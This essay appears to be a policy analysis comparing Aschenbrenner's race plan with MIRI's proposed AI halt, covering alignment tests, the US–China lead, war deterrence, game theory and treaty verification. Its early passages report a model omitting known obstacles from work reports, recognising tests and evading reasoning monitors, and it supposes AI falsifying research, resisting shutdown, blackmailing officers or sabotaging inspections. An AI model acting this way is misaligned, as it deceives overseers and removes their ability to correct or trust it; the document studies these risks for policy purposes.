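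OpenAI scrapped an earlier release and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that by then the company had resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. This makes an escape less likely, but it doesn't give a model the goal of staying within its limits.

In OpenAI's tests, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most measures. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may mean that safety is losing ground, because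 he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that no AI company had shown much willingness to make costly sacrifices for safety. Two years later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company cancelled a major release and held back a large training run until 28 August, which strengthens his case on a point he had doubted himself. Tests also caught GPT-6.1's faults before the public could use it. But the model showed those faults while OpenAI was looking, and the methods for finding hidden faults seem to be getting less reliable. That trend favours MIRI, because Aschenbrenner's plan depends on those methods just when the models become capable of doing alignment research.

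### Would a halt help the research?

A halt gives researchers more time, but the time is useful only if they can make progress without stronger models. MIRI's draft would still let them use existing models and do small training runs. Half an hour on the kind of chip Chen and colleagues used is roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, thousands of times below the 10²² FLOP at which the draft requires approval. All 1,601 attempts together would have stayed below that limit, not counting the compute that ran the agents. Officials would still have to decide whether using AI agents to search for better training methods was alignment work or the kind of AI research the draft bans.

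Aschenbrenner's description of the field suggests that a pause would be useful. In 2024 he saw easy gains everywhere and thought only a few dozen serious researchers were working on alignment. More people with more time could have made progress on the models that already existed. He has nevertheless argued strongly against a pause, and writes that using early AGI for safety research is the best route and "perhaps the only route".

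People who think safety research needs frontier models can point to work that had to wait for them. Researchers proposed ways for AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems before any model was good enough to test the ideas. The Claude incidents happened in test runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so nobody could have studied this behaviour in models that lost track of a task after a few minutes. Chen and colleagues add that some failures are new in the most capable models, or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to build a test. If most of the remaining problems are like this, researchers might do two years of productive work on existing models during a ten-year halt, then have nothing left to study for the other eight.

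The same evidence supports a halt. If people can discover a dangerous failure only by building the system that has it, they have no safe way to discover the failures that would kill everyone. Researchers would need to understand models well enough to predict those failures, and Scher and colleagues think the field is far too immature for that. A halt would give researchers time to develop that understanding, though they might not succeed.

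In Plan A, the AI Futures Project tries to avoid this problem by letting models improve slowly until they match the best human experts. Anthropic also supports slowing down so that safety research can keep pace with the models. Both proposals make more sense if alignment researchers need better models as well as time.

Together, the August study and the incidents suggest that researchers have a backlog of useful work on existing models and that new models will reveal problems they don't yet know about. A pause of a few years would help with the backlog. The case for a halt of several decades depends much more on the hope that researchers can learn to predict how systems they have never built will behave.

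### Results that should change minds

MIRI's researchers would consider a reliable way to find a model's hidden goals an important result. One team could train a capable model to have a secret goal, and another team could try to find and remove it without being told what it was. Aschenbrenner proposes planting flaws in models to see whether safety training removes them, and he cites early work in which the planted behaviour survived. If teams repeatedly found and removed secret goals, even in models that had information about such tests, that would undermine the claim that nobody can inspect what training has produced.

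Accurate predictions would be even stronger evidence. Researchers could study one generation of models, write down how they expect the next to misbehave, and check whether they were right. If they kept succeeding as models became more capable, there would be less reason to think the worst failures will come without warning. This still wouldn't prove that the method works for superintelligence, so someone who puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent might be only partly persuaded.

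Supporters of Aschenbrenner's plan should change their minds if automated researchers prove untrustworthy on work that people can't easily check. The clearest case would be a model that passed every audit, spent months on alignment research and then turned out to have falsified results to protect its own goals. Finding this out in a test, before anyone relied on the research, would be enough.

They should also worry if they can no longer trust a model's written reasoning. One possible red line Aschenbrenner suggests is that this reasoning must always remain readable and faithful to what the model is thinking. OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra don't show that a model has crossed that line, but a government project that had adopted the red line would have to decide whether to stop and investigate.

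A year without serious incidents should not change either side's view very much, because Aschenbrenner expects failures to be manageable while models are only somewhat more capable than people, and MIRI's researchers expect the worst failures to appear later.

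## How large is the American lead, and what would winning bring?

In Aschenbrenner's plan, alignment researchers get extra time only if the United States is far enough ahead of China to pause for a while. He wanted a lead of about two years. The main estimates of the lead from 2025 and 2026 range from three to ten months.

### Measuring the lead

Most of these estimates measure how long after an American model's release a new Chinese model can match it. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compared models this way on cybersecurity tasks. It found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

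Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August 2026, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to a late-November Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article says the gap could grow to nine months. Scher and colleagues' six-month figure for 2025 was a guess about how long the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused, which is a slightly different measure.

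Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm measured a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware listed the best Chinese model at 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American model at 65, a gap of 28 percent. The last two figures differ so much because they come from different tests and because American companies had released new models in the meantime.

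Measuring the lead in months is more useful, but these estimates compare models that companies have released. American companies often have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true lead may be longer. A Chinese company could also be keeping its best model private, which would make the true lead shorter.

Matching an old American model is also easier than overtaking a new one. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers on 8 September 2026 of "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If distillation does explain much of their progress, they might reach the American level within six months of an American pause and then slow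 down, because they would have nothing better to copy. A pause would then be safer than one would expect from the measured gap.

Theft could make the race much more dangerous, because a spy who copied a model's weights would erase the American lead at once. Rivals can also legally shorten the lead by using published research, or by distillation, which means training their own models on an American model's outputs. American companies can limit distillation by hiding a model's reasoning or not releasing the model, but neither step would stop a spy.

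Chips are now a larger obstacle for China than Aschenbrenner expected in 2024, when he thought electricity would be the tighter limit. The United States has since made it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in other Asian countries, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result. This is evidence that American policy can lengthen the lead, though so far it has added a few months at most.

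### What half a year would buy

Aschenbrenner imagined delaying for about six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure the models were safe. That delay would use up a six-month lead. It would cut a nine-month lead to three months, barely more than the two-month lead that he thought would leave no margin.

The project would therefore have to make the lead several times longer before using it. Slowing China would help, but building American AI faster would bring superintelligence sooner and give researchers less time to prepare.

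It is also unclear how long a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none had a clear answer. Qian thinks the main obstacle to slowing down is anxiety about China, and that many Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. If so, the US government might keep widening its lead and never feel safe enough to slow down.

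With a half-year lead, the project could still delay a training run for a few weeks after a worrying test, or move much of its compute to safety work without stopping. This might be enough if alignment is nearly solved, but it offers little to anyone who expects alignment to take many years.

### Would superintelligence defeat a nuclear power?

The lead matters so much to Aschenbrenner because he expects it to become a decisive advantage. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, yet the American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31.

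But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon uses the example of North Korea in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Its economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous to try. American superiority has not even persuaded North Korea to stop building them. The Gulf War is therefore a good guide to a war with China only if superintelligence could also stop China from retaliating.

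Aschenbrenner thinks it could. Besides the drone swarms, he imagines sensors that can find the quietest submarines, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Fearon doubts this because so many things would have to go right. The attacker would need to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. The plan would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it in real conditions. Even a superintelligence could not give a president a reliable estimate of its chance of success.

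The defender could also make the attack much harder. It could build decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could deliver warheads another way, such as by smuggling them into the attacker's country. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

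An imperfect attack could still be a disaster for the attacker. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that dozens of warheads might survive even an attack by miniature drones. He distinguishes an advantage large enough to win a war from one large enough to win with almost no losses. If a few Chinese missiles could still reach American cities, the United States might be able to win a war but not want to fight it.

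China might not wait for the attack, either. Miles Brundage, who wrote another chapter of the same collection, warns that a government might strike first if it believed, even wrongly, that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Fearon admits he doesn't know how a country could protect itself from an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the officers in charge of its weapons. He also thinks that a country able to disable its enemy's military networks might briefly gain a large advantage in conventional war. His countermeasures take time to build, and a few months' warning might not be enough.

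On present evidence, Fearon has the better case, because his countermeasures mostly use existing technology, while Aschenbrenner relies on weapons that nobody has built. Superintelligence might still find a way around those countermeasures, so they give reason to doubt a decisive advantage, particularly after a lead of only a few months, but they don't rule one out. The same doubt applies to a Chinese lead, and if a superintelligent China could not defeat the United States either, an American race to stop it would be less urgent.

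### Why a faster intelligence explosion makes months worth more

A six-month lead puts the United States further ahead when AI is improving faster. At the ordinary pace of research, it amounts to half a year's progress. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to make at least a decade of progress in a year. At that rate, the United States would be at least five years' progress ahead by the time China's own intelligence explosion began. At the speed-up of about 1.9 times that METR estimated inside Anthropic, it would be about one year's progress ahead.

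Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of a few months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast enough, because it might be the difference between having human-level AI and having far more capable AI. But that advantage might not last, because China's explosion would also be fast once it began, and the American one might slow down as researchers used up the easy improvements.

The United States would have to turn better software into military power before its lead ended. Fearon expects this to be slow, because an army needs factories, trained people and thousands of decisions before it can use a new weapon. Aschenbrenner's examples of what a country could do with a short lead avoid most of this work. They include hacking that shuts down an enemy's military, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and biological weapons.

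In a fast explosion, the United States would also lose more by pausing. If AI progress were ten times faster than usual, it would lose ten months of progress at the usual pace for every month it paused. Its leaders would have the strongest reason to keep going when Aschenbrenner most wants them to be able to stop.

### The race as a game

People who think a treaty is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does. The illustrative numbers below are one country's payoffs, where 0 is as bad as being conquered and 10 is winning. The other country faces the same payoffs.

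| | The rival halts | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 6 | 0 |
| **Race** | 10 | 3 |

A country does better by racing whether its rival halts (10 against 6) or races (3 against 0). Both countries therefore race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both halted.

Suppose that if either country races, there is a 50 percent chance that the AI escapes human control, which would be as bad for both countries as being conquered. This risk halves the value of racing.

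| | The rival halts | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 6 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 1.5 |

With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of losing control passes 40 percent. A country should then halt if it expects its rival to halt, and race if it expects its rival to race. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare.

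That figure depends on treating extinction as no worse than defeat. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, thought extinction was worse. Discussing whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. If losing control counts as −10 instead of 0, the game changes at 20 percent.

Fearon's doubts also make a halt easier to justify. If winning is worth only 7, because the loser would keep its nuclear deterrent, even someone who thinks extinction is no worse than defeat should prefer a mutual halt once the chance of losing control exceeds about 14 percent.

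Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues build a more detailed model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). It includes the size of the lead and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe in a race and vary how bad governments think that catastrophe would be. In the model, both governments race when they have little fear of catastrophe and neither is far ahead, but a halt is stable when both fear it enough.

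Their model also shows how a halt could fail if the leader fears catastrophe and pauses while the country behind it sees a chance to overtake. So the fears of Chinese leaders matter as much as those of American leaders. Roussel and colleagues present evidence that concern about AI is growing, but much of that evidence comes from open letters and polls of Americans, which reveal little about what Xi Jinping thinks. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

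Even in a stag hunt, each country needs some confidence that the other will halt. In the second table, a country should halt only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. If leaders think a mutual halt is far better than a race, they can accept much more doubt, and inspections can be less reliable.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should see the race as a stag hunt. They accept the assumptions that superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence would do. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

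The first danger is war, because China's leaders would have good reason to attack an American project before it finished, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also later argued. They would fear retaliation, but might judge a limited cyberattack or conventional missile strike less dangerous than letting the United States succeed.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then it would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its project, but the project would use too much electricity, equipment and staff to stay secret. Or China might believe it could still win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

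If better security kept Chinese spies out of American laboratories, China could no longer keep up by stealing, but it would have more reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general. They argue it is more likely if the first assumption is true, because a country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved extremely quickly. If progress were gradual, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. Rapid progress would also give researchers less time to adapt their safety methods. And an AI that could defeat China's military could defeat America's too if it escaped control.

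The third danger is that a successful project would destroy American democracy, because the few people who controlled the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer a mutual halt. They give it a value of 10, compared with 2 for racing alone and 1 if both race. With those numbers, a country should halt if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think a halt could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

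The argument is strong against anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be decisive. It doesn't apply to someone who denies this, but denying it removes much of the reason to race. The argument's weak point is the low value the paper gives to racing alone. The paper shows that war and loss of control are more likely than an advocate of racing might think, but not that they are likely enough to make victory worth only 2. Someone who is confident about alignment and thinks China would not dare attack could accept much of the paper and still see a prisoner's dilemma.

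Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race despite knowing the danger. Suppose American leaders believe there is a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligence will escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think both outcomes are equally bad, they should race unless they have reason to believe that China will hold back.

### The project's defence

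Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* six months before Katzke and Futerman's paper, but his essays already answer much of it. He fears a close race as much as they do, and his solution is a larger lead.

He also thinks that understanding superintelligence would make a treaty harder to keep. A Chinese government that understood it well enough to fear losing control of it would also understand that falling a few months behind could leave China behind permanently. It would be tempted to cheat and would expect the Americans to cheat too. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a government that fears losing control has little to gain by cheating. The disagreement is about whether the government would fear losing control more than falling behind.

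Delaney doubts that China would trust the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer once the United States is certain to win. As a safeguard, Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to stop anyone from building an AI that lacks this rule. American leaders might not accept such tight limits, and China would need a way to check that they had.

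A lead long enough to make the project safe would also frighten China, and neither government can measure the gap accurately enough to aim for an intermediate lead.

Sarah Kreps defends racing on different grounds. She argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. Getting through it quickly and openly might therefore make war less likely. This argument supports speed, but it does not fit a project that hides its researchers at a secure site.

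### What China wants

The arguments for a national project and for a halt both depend on China's aims. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg take the most distrustful view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute in Virginia. They write that China wants AI treaties because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

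Dodge and Hochberg's evidence is mainly China's record on trade agreements, along with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. They also cite espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broken into roughly four. Earlier that year China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt to write the rules for AI in China's favour. They conclude that the United States should cut off China's access to technology and develop AI as fast as it can.

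This is good evidence that China might cheat if it thought it could get away with it. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. But that treaty had no inspections, so the example also shows why a halt would need them. Past treaties cannot show whether China would want to build a superintelligence that might escape its control. Dodge and Hochberg say little about this, although they worry that AI systems have resisted being shut down. They also disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of their paper's section on recent events, and that they then edited it.

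Chinese statements offer some support for both views. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten China's political system, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). He feared "hostile forces" using it to spread rumours and find security flaws, and he named Claude and OpenAI's GPT models as examples. A minister with those fears might want a treaty that restrained American models, as Dodge and Hochberg would expect. He was not warning that China might lose control of its own AI, the fear that would make a halt attractive for its own sake. Other Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development.

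Some Chinese companies want superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a plan to build it, backed by more than $53 billion. But that doesn't mean the government has a crash programme to build it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They want the United States to improve safety at home and seek cooperation without provoking a race. Delaney says influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

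Chinese developers also release the weights of many of their best models, which is an odd choice if China hopes to use a secret lead to dominate other countries. Dodge and Hochberg think China does this to damage American companies' profits. They may be right, but that would still be a commercial strategy, not a race for a decisive weapon.

China's leaders have to judge American aims too. Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and an official commission has recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. If Chinese analysts read American statements the way Dodge and Hochberg read Chinese ones, they will conclude that the United States is racing and that its offers of restraint are a trick.

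Public evidence shows that China wants to be a leading AI power and will copy or steal American technology to become one. It doesn't show that the Chinese government has decided to race for superintelligence. The government could quickly decide to do so if AI progress alarms it, as Aschenbrenner expects. For now, an American project would be preparing for a Chinese effort that may not exist, and the project might provoke one.

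### Who would hold the power

Aschenbrenner's strongest reason for wanting the United States to win is his fear of a permanent Chinese dictatorship. He admits he does not know what China's leaders intend, but points to what they have already done, including detaining a million Uyghurs, crushing freedom in Hong Kong and censoring private messages. Superintelligence would probably not make such a government gentler.

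Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China, but they doubt that the United States would stay democratic. A company, project leader or group of officials that controlled the AI could use it to carry out a coup. A rushed, secret project would also give the public no say in how to prevent a coup.

One proposal is that the AI itself should follow constitutional principles and refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. This might work if nobody could secretly change the AI's training. But someone has to be able to correct the AI when its training goes wrong, and that person could also train it to obey illegal orders. The project would therefore need several institutions to approve any change, and they would need enough technical knowledge to understand it.

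Winning would also mean that an American president who mistreated foreigners or citizens no longer had to consider how rivals and allies might respond, as a president would today. Fearon similarly argues that racing for an AI with almost unlimited powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. If the advantage turned out to be smaller, as he expects, this danger would be smaller too.

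A halt avoids giving anyone that much power, but governments could abuse its inspections and lists of researchers. An authoritarian government could accuse a critic of illegal AI research, and a democratic one might be tempted to investigate companies that opposed it. A halt would also leave China's rulers in power, with today's AI and the surveillance they already have.

These dangers would grow if algorithms kept improving and inspectors had to start monitoring home computers. A five-year halt that covered only large data centres would be much less intrusive than one lasting fifty years.

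Abuses under a halt would be easier to reverse than a dictatorship with superintelligence. Courts could overrule inspectors, voters could replace the government, and soldiers could refuse orders, at least in countries where they can do so now. Someone who fears tyranny more than extinction could therefore support a limited halt, provided it had an end date or independent judges to review it.

A halt would not settle who eventually controls superintelligence. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the US and Chinese governments would run the halt and have the most influence over when to end it. If they decided superintelligence was safe to build, people elsewhere would have little say in what the two governments built or how they used it.

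## Could a halt be verified, and a breach answered in time?

Even if the American and Chinese governments both preferred a halt to a race, each would worry that the other had signed the agreement and carried on in secret. Aschenbrenner thinks this worry makes a treaty hopeless. MIRI's researchers think inspectors could reduce it enough for both governments to keep their word. Aschenbrenner and MIRI disagree about how much a cheater would need, how quickly others would notice, and what those others could do in the time left.

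### The breakout argument

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that breakout is too easy and too tempting. He explains in a footnote why he thinks AI differs from the weapons that past treaties controlled.

He argues that the treaties of the 1980s were stable because they left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither a crash programme by the other superpower nor a few secret bombs in a smaller country could have overpowered it.

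Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement becomes unstable if it cuts weapons to very low levels or if technology is changing quickly. In the second case, a country that starts a crash programme can make its rivals' weapons obsolete. His example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. He cites a paper arguing that such limits made the peace less stable.

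The naval example is less one-sided than he suggests. The treaty's limits held for more than a decade and ended because Japan gave open notice in 1934 that it would leave, not because of a secret breakout. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for their own plan because it made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships they already had. It shows that strict limits can last for years, but also that a country that resents them may eventually leave and start building.

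An AI halt would face both of the problems in Aschenbrenner's footnote. AI methods have been improving quickly, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. MIRI's plan also has no equivalent of the thousands of remaining warheads. A country that discovered a breach would have no superintelligence of its own to fall back on, so it would have to stop the violator before the violator built one.

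Aschenbrenner acknowledges that his claim depends on a lead of only months being decisive, and that it applies mainly to a tight race around the time of the first superintelligence. He also argues that climate treaties have a poor record, even though climate change is a far easier problem. That comparison is weaker, because a climate treaty needs almost every country to change its whole economy, while a halt could begin with two governments and a few dozen companies.

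### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start with chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that tracking chips is easier than finding secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and developers are learning to spread one training run across many small sites.

Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to list every cluster above the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 or more H100s on the first day, those of about 1,000 by day ten, and those of about 100 by day 100. Clusters near the 16-chip limit might take until the second year, which suggests that countries would miss the deadline for them.

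Large sites are hard to hide because they need heavy power lines and give off heat that satellites can detect. Intelligence agencies can probably find a site with around 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. To find smaller clusters, governments would rely on their domestic powers. They could make owners report their chips, check the sales records of Nvidia and the companies that build servers, pay people to hand chips over, and send undercover officers to buy chips on the black market. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use as much electricity as a large data centre, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

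Each government would then have to convince the other that it was hiding nothing. Sales records would help, since even a secret state project probably bought its chips from a supplier. They would help much less with the smuggled H100s already in China.

New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China would have to let foreign inspectors into its chip factories, which may be one of its hardest concessions.

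### Checking what the chips do

Data centres can legitimately run existing models, so inspectors need to distinguish this work (inference) from training a new model. Some methods are ready, but Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of those they studied needed years of development. They remained hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, if governments allow inspectors inside data centres, verification depends less on the chips themselves.

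| Method | How soon governments could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals in declared data centres | Now | Cannot reveal undeclared sites |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Soon, with minor changes to existing equipment | New training methods might need less data traffic |
| Rerunning a sample of the work an operator declares | After building a data centre that both sides trust | Could expose company or military secrets |
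| A secure monitoring processor added to each existing chip | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to install it | A government might tamper with it |
| Strong security built into new chips | Two to five years of development | Older chips would not have it |

The slow connections would hinder training more than answering users' questions, because chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could run a model, but many groups could not easily combine to train one.

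Nuclear inspection is a useful precedent for the cameras and seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world. The comparison is less helpful for judging what happens inside a chip, because a camera can show that nobody has moved a machine but not what it is computing.

As a fallback, MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't confirm, and inspectors check that they stay off. This needs no new technology, so a halt would not have to wait for better ways to verify what running chips are doing. Until those methods exist, though, people would lose the services that the switched-off chips provide.

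Recent AI progress has made inspection harder in another way. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research for inference alone to bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR has since found that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, which makes that view hard to maintain. Inspectors would now have reason to check what models are working on, and to do that they would have to read or filter what users do with them. Companies already do some of this to catch people trying to make biological weapons, but nobody knows how well it would work against a government trying to hide an AI research programme.

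### Checking research

A small team can do a great deal of AI research without a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s, half the amount MIRI's draft would let anyone own unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

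Researchers working in secret would still have trouble finding out which of their ideas mattered. Many methods that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important methods show their full value only at scale. Testing them properly takes more chips, which gives inspectors a better chance of detecting the work.

Scher lists 28 possible methods for checking research or discouraging it, and says that some are not ready and others may turn out to be undesirable. The ones aimed at secret projects depend mostly on people:

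- Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. The American financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Officials from both countries could interview researchers with the relevant skills. Scher thinks there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, few enough to keep track of many.
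- Inspectors could search offices and computers at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such inspections, but no member has ever used it.

MIRI's draft would give inspectors access within 24 hours and allow up to twenty such inspections a year in each country. An operator could delete files in that time but could not move thousands of chips unnoticed, especially since officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles.

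Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China, where informants would take a far greater personal risk. Scher and colleagues hope that people inside a secret project would come forward because they feared superintelligence. This is plausible in a country whose leaders have told the public that the danger is real, but such a government is also the least likely to cheat.

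Companies that declared themselves could host permanent auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has since 1978. Scher also suggests that an AI system could read all their code and report only prohibited work, which would protect trade secrets. Someone would have to confirm that the AI had seen everything, could not be tricked, and was not sabotaging the inspection. Governments could then be relying on an AI's honesty to enforce a halt they had imposed because they could not be sure AI was honest.

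Legal penalties would also leave less research for inspectors to find. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. AI systems that do research complicate the estimate, because people can copy them easily and run the smaller ones on ordinary computers.

### What a cheater would need

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them need two years to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A country that broke the agreement would want to go much further. It might want a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, two and a half times the highest estimate for GPT-4. Finishing that run in three months would take about 13,000 chips, each doing about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations.

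That many H100s cost about $400 million at 2025 prices and draw about nine megawatts, not counting cooling. Intelligence agencies could probably find such a site. If the country took a year over the run, it would need only about 3,200 chips, and agencies would be less likely to find them. Even the lowest estimate of smuggled H100s in China, about 100,000, would be enough for seven of the three-month runs at once.

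Better algorithms quickly reduce these numbers. The next table shows how many H100s would be needed to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months. It uses the threefold yearly reduction in compute from MIRI's draft as the rate of progress before a ban. The last column assumes that a research ban cuts effort to 10 percent of its earlier level, the top of Scher's range, and that progress slows in proportion.

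| Years into the halt | Algorithms improve at the old rate | Algorithms improve at a tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 1 | 4,300 | 11,500 |
| 3 | 480 | 9,200 |
| 5 | 53 | 7,400 |
| 10 | less than 1 | 4,300 |

If research continued at the old rate for five years, a cheater willing to wait a year could match the training run with 13 chips, fewer than the 16 that anyone may own without monitoring. Limits on chips alone would therefore fail within a few years. With an effective research ban, a ten-year halt would weaken the limits only as much as one ordinary year of progress does now. The ban is the hardest part of MIRI's plan to verify, and how long the rest would work depends on it.

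These figures depend on how much compute superintelligence takes, which nobody knows. If it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a three-month run today would need about 1.3 million H100s, which no country could hide easily. The figures also assume that the cheater trains a model from scratch. A cheater that had stolen a frontier model's weights could start from those and might need much less compute.

### Gan's shrinking response window

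In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to study how long two rivals could keep a pause going. In the model, one rival is six months behind the other. This follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader has already discovered.

If the leader stops alone, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up rather than six. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project and calculates that, for them to be consistent, the follower must get 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month.

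If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later has more computing power, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. A breach at the start of the pause gives the leader 12 months to respond, a breach after one year gives it 8.6 months, and a breach after two years gives it 5.7.

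To see whether governments would keep the agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and escapes detection gets 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent (0.7 ÷ 2.2).

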